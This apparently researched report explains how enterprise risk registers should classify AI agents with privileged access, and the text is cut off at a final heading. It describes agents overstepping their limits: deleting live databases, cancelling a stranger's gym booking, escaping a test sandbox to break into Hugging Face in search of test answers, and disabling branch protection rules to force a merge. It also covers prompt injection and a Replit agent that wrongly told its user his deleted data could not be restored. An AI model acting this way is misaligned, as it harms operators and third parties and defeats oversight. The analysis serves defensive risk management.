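# How enterprise risk registers should classify AI agents with privileged access

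## What does a risk register record, and what is a privileged service?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Companies now give agents accounts and tools that let them change records, send messages, spend money and alter the systems that run the business. The title of OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) refers to this shift. An agent with that much access can also act outside the task its operator set, and a company that takes this possibility seriously needs to record it.

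Organisations usually record the risks posed by an AI agent in a risk register, which lists the risks they have identified. An agent could fit under several headings. It resembles a powerful account that an attacker might take over and, in some ways, an employee who misuses legitimate access. It also often comes from an outside supplier, and it may deserve its own entry. Choosing among these options requires knowing how registers work and how software gains privileged access inside a company.

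### The fields of a register

Enterprise risk management means considering all of an organisation's significant risks together, rather than having finance, legal and IT each consider only their own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on how to include cybersecurity risks, and revised it in December 2025. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a register template with twelve fields and fills it in for an imaginary organisation. One entry covers ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays.

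| Field | What goes in it | The ransomware entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A number for the entry | 2 |
| Priority | Its rank among the entries | 1 |
| Risk description | A short scenario | An outside attacker deploys ransomware and financial systems become unavailable |
| Risk category | A shared theme for sorting and combining entries | System and Information Integrity |
| Likelihood | The estimated probability of the scenario | 0.9 |
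| Impact | The estimated consequences | 0.9 |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined | 80% (high) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of the response | $3.7 million |
| Response description | The planned measures | Segment internal networks; improve backup plans |
| Risk owner | Whoever is accountable for the risk | A named person, with a backup |
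| Status | Where things stand | Open |

Exposure combines a risk's likelihood and its impact. Quinn and colleagues multiply the two, so a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9 give 0.81, which appears in the register as 80%. A thief taking a PC from the reception area is nearly as likely (0.75) but does little harm (0.1), so the exposure is 7.5% and the organisation accepts the risk at no cost. It transfers the risk of a natural disaster cutting its communications (0.4 times 0.3, or 12%) by buying insurance for $125,000. Avoiding a risk means making sure that the event cannot occur, often by giving up the activity. For an agent, that might mean not connecting it to the payment system, or not deploying it at all. The template does not specify where a figure such as 0.9 comes from, and how best to combine the two estimates is a separate question.

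The owner field can be hard to fill for an agent, because the person who configured the agent, the person who runs the systems it touches and the person who signed the supplier's contract may be three different people. The register should stay short, so Quinn and colleagues put assumptions, history and detailed analysis into a linked risk detail record. An agent's list of tools and permissions would belong there.

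### Risk scenarios

The description field holds a risk scenario, which describes the cause, the event, the assets affected and the resulting harm. Many organisations write down a worry instead. Quinn and colleagues give the example "I'm worried about floods" and point out that nobody can analyse it without more information.

In their example of a complete scenario, construction work severs a critical fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, the data centre loses its communications, and the company's financial systems become unavailable. The construction work is the source of uncertainty. The missing conduit is a predisposing condition, meaning something already true that lets the event happen or makes it worse. The cable and the financial systems are the resources affected, and the loss of availability is the result. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM*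 (2025), a companion volume, calls these same parts threat, vulnerability, asset and consequence.

The detail is useful because each part suggests a precaution. The company can lay conduit, run a second cable by another route, or keep a way of making payments while the data centre is offline. An entry that reads "AI agent goes rogue", like one that reads only "flood", doesn't suggest any specific precaution.

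### From system to enterprise

In its guidance, NIST assumes that organizations keep risk registers at three levels. The owner of each system, such as a payroll application, keeps a register for it. The business unit combines the registers of its systems, and the enterprise combines those of its units. The enterprise then puts these cybersecurity risks together with financial, legal and other risks in one enterprise risk register. Senior leaders select the most important risks from that register as the enterprise's risk profile.

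NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) describes how risk managers combine risk registers for the next level of the organization. They put all the entries into one list and tag each with its origin so that it can be traced back. Entry 1 from System A, for example, becomes A-1. They convert the columns to a common format, such as by mapping "high, medium, low" onto 1, 2 and 3. Then they merge duplicates, drop entries too small to matter at the next level and look for risks that owners have treated differently. If two system owners mitigate a risk and a third accepts it, the combined register should show both responses.

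The category field matters here because NIST sorts entries by it first. In its example, separate parts of a business unit have each listed the theft of sensitive documents as a risk. One entry covers internal business papers, another patient health records, and a third employees' financial information. The unit's risk manager replaces the three entries with one. The new entry must still state the kinds of information at stake, since the likelihood and impact may differ for each. It also needs an owner at the unit level with the accountability and authority to manage the combined risk.

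Suppose three departments run agents with similar access, built on the same model. One files the risk under access control, another under suppliers and the third under system integrity, so sorting by category separates the three entries. Each may look too small to report to senior leaders, who may never learn that the company has taken the same risk three times. This can be avoided, because NIST expects some manual adjustment and wants the original registers to remain open to any manager, but only if somebody notices that the entries are related. A debatable category used for all of the company's agents is therefore less of a problem than several inconsistent ones.

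### Risk before and after controls

Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains once they are in force. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because almost every organisation has already done something about its risks. Quinn and colleagues therefore mostly use "current risk", which takes existing measures into account. They also note that, from the second round of assessment onward, people use "inherent" for the risk level before the next response, even though it already reflects the previous round's controls.

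A column for inherent likelihood can therefore mean different things in different registers. With an agent, an unauthorised payment may be much more likely if nobody has to approve payments than if a person must approve each one, so a reader needs to know which case the figure assumes. In this report, inherent risk always means the risk before any controls.

Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on risk appetite and risk tolerance. Risk appetite is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders are willing to take to meet the organisation's objectives. Risk tolerance applies that appetite to a particular case, preferably with a number. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite statement is that email should be available for the large majority of a 24-hour period, and the matching tolerance is that no interruption in core hours may last more than five minutes. NIST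 describes a university that expects students to lose some laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data. It tolerates losing up to 10% of the laptops, but only if it bans sensitive information from them.

Practitioners compare each exposure with the tolerance. They can accept a risk that is within the limit, and add controls or share the risk with another party if it is above. If neither is enough, they can ask their leaders to reconsider the tolerance. They should avoid a risk that nobody can treat at a reasonable cost. For example, a company with an appetite for automating routine purchases might set a tolerance that no agent may commit more than $500 without a named person's approval. An auditor can check compliance with that limit against the payment log.

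### What an agent consists of

The model in most current agents is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Ordinary software, often called a harness, passes the model its instructions, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. It carries out these actions through tools, such as a function that sends an email or changes a database record. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to prove that it may access other systems. Memory holds information from earlier steps or sessions. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists similar components and adds external data sources and planning workflows. It also notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task.

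A model on its own only produces text. It can change a customer's record when somebody has connected it to a tool and supplied a credential that the database accepts. Two agents built on the same model can therefore pose very different risks, and so can one agent under two settings. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that a company can limit to making changes through enabled tools, within the scopes of their connections (a scope is a defined portion of what an account may do). Actions that change something require human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can configure that behaviour. To describe the risk, a register entry must therefore record the approval setting as well as the product.

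### Accounts, privilege and their misuse

A privileged account can do things that an ordinary user's account cannot. A database administrator's login, for example, may be able to delete the entire customer table. A service account belongs to a program, such as the account that payroll software uses to log in to the database each night. Non-human identity is a broader term for any account, key or token that belongs to software, such as the key an online shop's software uses to charge a card.

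A privileged service is software that runs under an identity with more power over systems or data than an ordinary user has, such as backup software that can read every file on a server. An agent becomes a privileged service when somebody gives it such an identity, however capable its model is. Some agents work through the login of the employee who uses them and have the same power as that employee.

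The standard rule for granting access is least privilege, which means that an identity gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The extra access has not yet caused harm in such a case, but anyone who takes control of the bot gets access to the whole company's meetings.

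An attacker may not have to steal an agent's credentials to misuse its access. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly, and the logs look normal because a trusted identity took these actions. A register can record this as a complete scenario, with the compromised tool as the threat, the excessive and unreviewed access as the vulnerability, the contracts and funds as the assets, and the fraudulent payments as the consequence.

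Prompt injection is one way to confuse such a deputy. It is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent treats as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a command in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware.

Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, through malice, carelessness or manipulation by others. NIST's examples include an employee who accidentally discloses legal documents about a coming merger, and one who diverts financial transactions for personal gain. Manipulation would cover a clerk who pays a forged invoice because a caller pretended to be the finance director.

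### Uncontrolled autonomous execution

In this report, uncontrolled autonomous execution means an agent completing consequential actions outside its authorised task, with no intervening independent decision that could stop them. Another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios fits this definition closely. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and lets it write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

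The agent's permissions allowed the deletion, but its task did not include it. The definition is based on the task rather than on access, which is often wider than anybody intended. A company that never wrote down what an agent was for will therefore struggle to say when it went beyond that.

A wrong answer that a person reads and rejects is not uncontrolled autonomous execution, because no action followed. Neither is a payment that an agent proposes and an approver declines, though the company may well want to log it as a near miss. The decision has to be independent of the agent. It can come from a person who sees the proposed action and can refuse it, or from a separate program that can block it. An agent that reviews its own plan and goes ahead does not meet this requirement. The term also excludes mistakes inside the authorised task. If a refund agent pays the right customer twice, the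 loss belongs with ordinary processing errors.

That last distinction can be unclear. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The case counts, because permission to keep a system running is better read as excluding permission to remove its protection, even though the agent did its job in a literal sense. A task description that put security settings off limits would have removed the ambiguity.

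The definition applies regardless of cause. Deleting the firewall logs would still count if the request had come from text hidden in an email, or if the agent had decided on its own that the logs took up too much space.

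## How have agents gone beyond their authorised tasks?

An agent can exceed its authorised task for several unrelated reasons. A register entry should specify which reason applies, because a precaution that works against one may do nothing about another.

### Five causes

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, lists eight classes of attack and failure to test for. The list mixes causes, such as prompt injection, with results, such as the disclosure of sensitive data, which could follow from almost any cause. It has no class for a model that pursues a goal of its own, although the guide mentions misaligned agents elsewhere. A register that sorts by cause alone would have five categories: a misjudged task, manipulation, stolen credentials, runaway repetition and an unintended goal.

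OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that misjudges what its task includes. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may already have approved the vendor, and the amount may be within the agent's payment limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may instead infer that the renewal is part of processing invoices.

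The example is hypothetical, but a spending limit alone would not prevent such a case. Under a $500 limit, an agent could renew a $300 contract that nobody at the company had chosen to renew. The renewal would need no approval, and the payment would look normal in the log.

Manipulation means an outsider gets the agent to do something its operator didn't ask for. In another of OpenAI's examples, a case of prompt injection, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software component and disable a security test. An attacker could also tamper with a tool the agent uses or plant false information in its memory. In each case the attacker wants the result and may try again by another route, so the likelihood of manipulation depends partly on who can put text in front of the agent and what they would gain.

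Attackers who steal an agent's credentials may use them without the agent acting at all. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen tokens connecting Drift, an AI chat product sold by Salesloft, to customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens directly to copy data from hundreds of companies. Strictly speaking, this isn't uncontrolled autonomous execution, because the agent didn't do anything. The term would apply if a thief used stolen credentials to give an agent new work.

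In runaway repetition, an agent does harm by acting too many times, even though each action might be harmless alone. OpenAI's guide mentions repeated actions that disrupt services, create costs or spread errors. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, sustained activity by the company's own agents caused an outage of an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Some of that activity was also unauthorised in other ways, so repetition wasn't the only problem. A task description can rule out runaway repetition only if it sets numerical limits, such as how often the agent may retry or how many sub-agents it may start.

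The remaining cause is a model pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. In earlier experiments, it found models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. It has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail.

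It can be hard to distinguish an unintended goal from a misjudged task. One way is to ask whether the operator would recognise the agent's goal. The invoice agent's goal was to process the invoices, which is what the company wanted. A clearer task description might well have prevented the renewal. It would be less useful against a model with a different goal, which might interpret the limit correctly and still exceed it.

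Events often have more than one cause. If an attacker's text sends an agent into a loop, for example, the register can list manipulation as the cause and the missing retry limit as a vulnerability. A single entry for all five would be worse, because a company that had bought a prompt injection filter might mark the whole entry as treated, even though the filter would do nothing about the subscription.

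### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Replit's AI agent, which builds and runs software for users, deleted a live database during a code freeze. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using the agent to build an application. The freeze meant that the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but it still had access to the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin discovered the deletion within about a day by questioning the agent. Its replies also wrongly stated that he could not restore the data, which he recovered by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate its customers' live databases from their test ones.

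The agent wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation is more generated text, which may have little to do with how it selected the action. It is easier to identify the vulnerability, which was that the freeze existed only as an instruction and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported a similar loss. A coding agent, running in the programming tool Cursor on a Claude model, was doing routine work on a test copy of the company's system when it had a problem with its credentials. By Crane's account, the agent looked for a workaround and found a token in an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion of stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to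 hold the live database and the most recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Rental businesses lost their bookings until the hosting company, Railway, recovered the data.

In both cases, the agent appears to have misjudged its task. Lemkin wanted a working application and PocketOS wanted a working test system, and there is no sign that either agent was pursuing another goal. Replit's agent used access it routinely had, while the PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the job. A risk register entry listing only the permissions deliberately assigned to the PocketOS agent would have missed that credential.

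### A place on a waiting list

An Australian case from August 2026 caused much less harm, but the harm fell on a stranger. A man named Andrew, who was using an AI agent to book gym classes, was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. According to a report by the broadcaster ABC, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent tested whether it could cancel the reservation of the person in first place. The cancellation went through, and Andrew moved up to third.

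Andrew's AI agent could send requests to his gym's booking system, and the gym's software was supposed to check what each user was allowed to do. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software checked permissions when someone booked a class or joined a waitlist, but not when someone removed another customer from the waitlist. The agent removed another customer and immediately told Andrew. It could not undo the change, and the customer could only rejoin at the back. Nobody appears to have contacted that person.

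The Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the case the day after the ABC's report. It linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. In the terms used here, it is a misjudged task, because Andrew had asked whether something was possible and the agent found out by doing it.

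### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, groups cases from the company's own testing and everyday work into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool.

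In the best-known case, Anthropic gave the model Claude Haiku 4.5 access to the live web and told it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It told the police in early October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

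Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A list of prohibitions leaves open whatever its writer didn't think of. This is another misjudged task, and Anthropic thinks the model was probably just producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. The harm was small mainly because of the website's spam filter, which had nothing to do with Anthropic.

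In other cases the model ran into an obstacle and worked around it. A Claude model working on a researcher's statistics project found an access token in a dashboard that a state agency had put online, and used it to search the agency's database without paying the required fee. Another, which could not reach a tool hosted by a university, used a software flaw to run commands on the university's server. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence" and classifies most of the cases this way. The researcher did want the statistics, so the goal was legitimate, but the model pursued it by unauthorised means. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and knew of none that involved customer data.

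In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Because their task description was wrong, it would be unfair to attribute these incidents to the models' judgement alone, and the risk register entry should also record the operator's error. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant records.

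### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the most serious documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, with only the internet access they needed to install software packages. They got around the isolation and went looking for the test's solutions, which they had inferred might be on Hugging Face's systems.

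Published dates for the incident vary because they mark different events. The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, during a training run. According to OpenAI's timeline, they regained outside access on 8 July. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the earliest action that the company could recover to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the latest to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The activity inside OpenAI's own network continued until 19 July.

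The usual figure of about 17,600 actions also comes from Hugging Face's later timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gave "more than 17,000 recorded events", and Dubach calculates a total of 17,613 from the later daily counts. The figure covers everything that Hugging Face could reconstruct, including two days before the agents entered its production systems. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed. The figure therefore measures how much the agents tried to do and is a poor guide to the damage.

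The agents started with very little authorised access but gained administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers that work together) and, separately, in one of OpenAI's own. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared to be connected with this test or a related one. They also obtained credentials for internal services, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace those credentials. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said the events didn't affect its customers' data, but it took the main model out of use and delayed some of its research. In late August, its largest planned training run of this type was still on hold.

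Hugging Face detected the intrusion within about two days of the agents entering its production systems. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained outside access, and OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not understand the significance. An organisation can therefore have evidence for weeks before anyone with the authority to act recognises it.

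The main cause was that the models pursued an unintended goal. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit particular programs, but they tried to get a passing result by other means. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

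A simple misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain this well. In its recorded reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of solving the task. Another stopped because of similar doubts, but continued after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. This resembles manipulation, except that no outsider was involved. Some agents refused to take part. There is also little sign that the agents wanted to do damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation.

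### One event in two registers

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that Hugging Face and OpenAI's first disclosures described the same intrusion from opposite sides. Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous agent whose underlying model it could not identify, and it informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack. The table below uses the companies' accounts to illustrate how each might fill in the four parts of a risk scenario.

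| Part of the scenario | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An outside agent of unknown origin | Its own models, during a test |
| Vulnerability | Flaws in the processing of uploaded datasets | Incomplete isolation; monitoring that did not cover these tests; early signs that went no further |
| Assets | Internal datasets and service credentials | Its research systems, and other companies' systems |
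| Consequence | Unauthorised access and the cost of recovery | Harm to another company, delayed research and possible legal liability |

For Hugging Face, this was an external intrusion, which a register that already covers attacks by outsiders could accommodate with few changes. For OpenAI, it was a failure of the company's own system. Because the right classification depends on whose register it is, an entry should state whether the agent belongs to the company or to somebody else. A company that uses agents may need both entries, since it can be harmed by other people's agents as well as cause harm through its own.

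Registers can easily omit damage to systems the company doesn't own, which the OpenAI column includes. If the assets field lists only the company's own property, the register will show little harm from an agent that breaks into another firm. The company may still face consequences. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer intrusion. The gym case is similar but much smaller. Andrew's agent had exceeded his request, but from the gym's software company's perspective, a customer had exploited a missing check.

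A company may also misclassify an incident at first. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July, four days before it realised that its own models were responsible. During those four days, OpenAI might reasonably have recorded the incident as an attack on a partner. Anyone investigating an apparent outside attack by an agent should also check their own agents' logs.

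### What the cases leave open

These cases show that agents go beyond their authorised tasks, with real consequences, even without an attacker. The evidence for the Hugging Face intrusion is particularly good. Both companies reconstructed it from their own records, OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour. The accounts of the two deleted databases rely more on the people who lost the data.

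Misjudging the task is the most common cause among these incidents, and it occurred in products from different companies, in both tests and ordinary use. The evidence that agents pursued an unintended goal comes mainly from one large incident, and the example of runaway repetition comes from the events leading up to it. None of the incidents began with prompt injection, but this doesn't show that prompt injection is rare. Most of the cases became public because developers examined their own models' behaviour or a user described a loss, and neither is a systematic search for manipulation by outsiders.

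Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own records, it found no incidents of similar or worse severity beyond the four it already knew of. A company can't use either figure as the likelihood that its invoice agent will go beyond its authorised tasks, because the institute's test asked a model with reduced safeguards to break into things, and in many of the records Anthropic searched, the model had little opportunity to do any harm.

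The published cases are also a skewed sample. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but the false police tip went unnoticed for more than two months, and a subscription renewed by mistake might never be noticed. Companies also don't always disclose what they find. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed only after the Wall Street Journal approached it that its Gemini model had got into three companies' websites during a test in May 2026. Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate, because calculating one also requires the number of tasks in which agents had the same access and stayed within their limits.

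## How far does an agent resemble a compromised privileged account?

Many risk registers already have an entry for a compromised privileged account, such as when an attacker obtains an administrator's login and uses it to copy or destroy data. An agent with an administrator's access could do the same damage, so the easiest option is to record the agent under that entry.

### The case for the comparison

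An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do, whatever makes it go wrong. If an agent can read invoices but has no means of paying them, it won't make an unauthorised payment, whether it has misjudged its task, followed an attacker's instructions or pursued a goal of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, states that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" agents can introduce. This helps a risk owner because a database administrator can list everything an agent's account may delete, even though nobody can predict everything the agent might try.

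Excess access can also lie unused for a long time before it causes harm. The token that wiped PocketOS's live database already had permission to delete stored data before any agent found it. A review of the company's tokens could have found the problem, even if a review of the agent's past behaviour would have found nothing wrong. People who manage privileged accounts already treat an unused administrator right as a risk because of what somebody could do with it.

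When an agent causes harm, the logs show the actions of an identity that other systems trust. The same happens when an attacker uses a stolen administrator login, because the logs record the account and not the person using it. Detection software usually looks for departures from normal behaviour, so it may miss both.

The comparison is also useful in practice, because a company that runs privileged accounts already has people, tools and procedures for them and could extend these to agents instead of creating new ones. This fits the six agencies' advice to manage AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

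### The procurement agent, step by step

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation gives its agent broad access to make purchasing easier, and checks the permissions only at deployment. Other agents then come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly. These failings all precede the attack and are familiar from the management of privileged accounts. Fixing them would have reduced the loss. For instance, if the agent could prepare payments but not approve them, the attacker would have needed to deceive somebody else as well.

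The attack starts with a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and differs from an ordinary account takeover because the attacker doesn't need a copy of the agent's key. The agent acts as a confused deputy, using its own key on the attacker's behalf, and no alert goes off. If the security team replaced the key, the agent would receive the new one and might continue to act on the attacker's requests. The team would have to find and disconnect the compromised tool, but the actions would be logged under the agent's name.

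The scenario also shows why rating a tool in isolation is risky. The tool was low-risk by itself, but it could influence an agent that approved payments, so its rating should have reflected that agent's privileges.

### What the classification brings with it

Treating an agent as a privileged account commits the company to several established practices:

- An inventory lists every agent and its access, and staff regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running.
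- A named owner answers for the agent and decides whether it still needs its access.
- A separate identity for each agent lets the logs distinguish it from other agents and from the people it works for.
- Short-lived credentials expire when the job is done, so a stolen or forgotten copy soon becomes useless.
- A periodic access review checks whether each permission still matches the agent's task.
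- Session logs record which tools the agent used and what it changed, in a place where the agent cannot edit them.
- Revocation cancels the agent's access quickly, including any access it has passed on to sub-agents.

In a filing to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, compares letting an agent use a person's login to giving someone else your password. If something then goes wrong, investigators can't tell from the logs whether the person or the agent was responsible. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey which found that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

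Some of the practices need adapting for agents. In a normal access review, a manager confirms that an employee still needs certain permissions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that this process relies on managers and employees vouching for access, so agents' access goes unreviewed. A company therefore needs to name an owner for each agent before it can review the agent's access properly. Credentials can also be poorly suited to agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that companies commonly run short-lived agents but don't always realise that the credentials should be equally short-lived.

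### When there is no intruder to remove

After an account takeover, a company removes the intruder, replaces the credential and checks what the intruder touched. The repairs may be extensive, but the company knows what it must do before the account is safe to use again. An agent can do harm while using valid credentials exactly as the system allows, in which case there is no intruder to remove.

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case that the security company Pluto Security found in an agent's conversation log. A developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent turned the rules off, merged the change and turned them back on. The case shows no sign of an intruder or a stolen password. Replacing only the agent's key would not have prevented it from doing the same thing the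 next day.

Such cases appear to be common in Pluto's wider data. Pluto recorded 74,037 findings of medium risk or higher in AI conversations from September and October 2026. In 55% of them, an agent had used tools it legitimately held in a way that put data or systems at risk. Prompt injection that hijacked an agent's goal accounted for less than 1%. These findings come from a security vendor and are not confirmed losses, and some of the tool misuse may have been within the agent's task. A well-hidden injection could also look like ordinary misuse. Even so, a register entry that assumes an attacker would poorly describe most of what Pluto found.

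The comparison fits some of the causes of uncontrolled autonomous execution better than others.

| Cause | Is there an intruder? | Does replacing the credential help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged task | No | No, because the agent may make the same mistake again |
| Manipulation | There is an outsider, who may never hold a credential | Not by itself; someone must remove the planted text or compromised tool |
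| Stolen credentials | Yes | Yes, once the intruder has no other way in |
| Runaway repetition | No | Revoking the credential may stop the loop, but a new one may let it resume |
| Unintended goal | No | No, and the agent may look for another credential |

Only stolen credentials fit the usual account-takeover entry completely. Revoking access still helps in the other cases, because it can stop the agent while people investigate. But before they restore access, they need to change something else, such as the task description, the permissions or the model.

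The argument that permissions limit harm also needs qualifying, because they do so only if the systems around the agent enforce them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went far beyond the access they started with. NIST warned in its August post that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit software flaws or find orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody is responsible for them. Assuming that permissions will be enforced may be reasonable for a scheduling agent with two tools, but it is a poor assumption for an agent that can run code, reach the company's network and find software flaws.

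### A test of agents in privileged environments

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), Goel, of Microsoft, examines how harm can occur when the infrastructure works as designed and the agent is "benign but fallible". Goel describes an agent as a model, its tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available to it. Risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task requires and the tools pass it on.

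Some of the excess comes from the tools, as when a company gives an agent a general command line for a job that only involves editing files. Goel calls this a capability-intent mismatch. The rest is ambient authority, meaning credentials, network access and other powers available in the environment where the agent runs. For example, an agent may be able to use a database password stored on its machine even if nobody assigned the password to it.

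To illustrate these risks, Goel built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools for reading files, writing files, running commands, sending web requests and starting an automated pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with a simple defence, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the intended scope of its task.

| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
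|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the command line when file tools would do | Restrict the agent to an approved list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Files in the project contain planted instructions | Filter the content | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Secrets are available in the environment | Remove the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

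The results support part of the case for treating agents as privileged accounts. Removing unneeded tools and secrets eliminated the unsafe runs, while filtering the text the agent read eliminated half of them. But in the first scenario, an agent exceeded its intended scope with no attacker involved, using a tool it had been given.

Goel presents this small test as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common these problems are. A result of zero in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four. "Unsafe" is also a broad label, which in the first scenario covered unnecessary use of a powerful tool. No secrets leaked in any of those runs.

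### Why valid access does not settle the question

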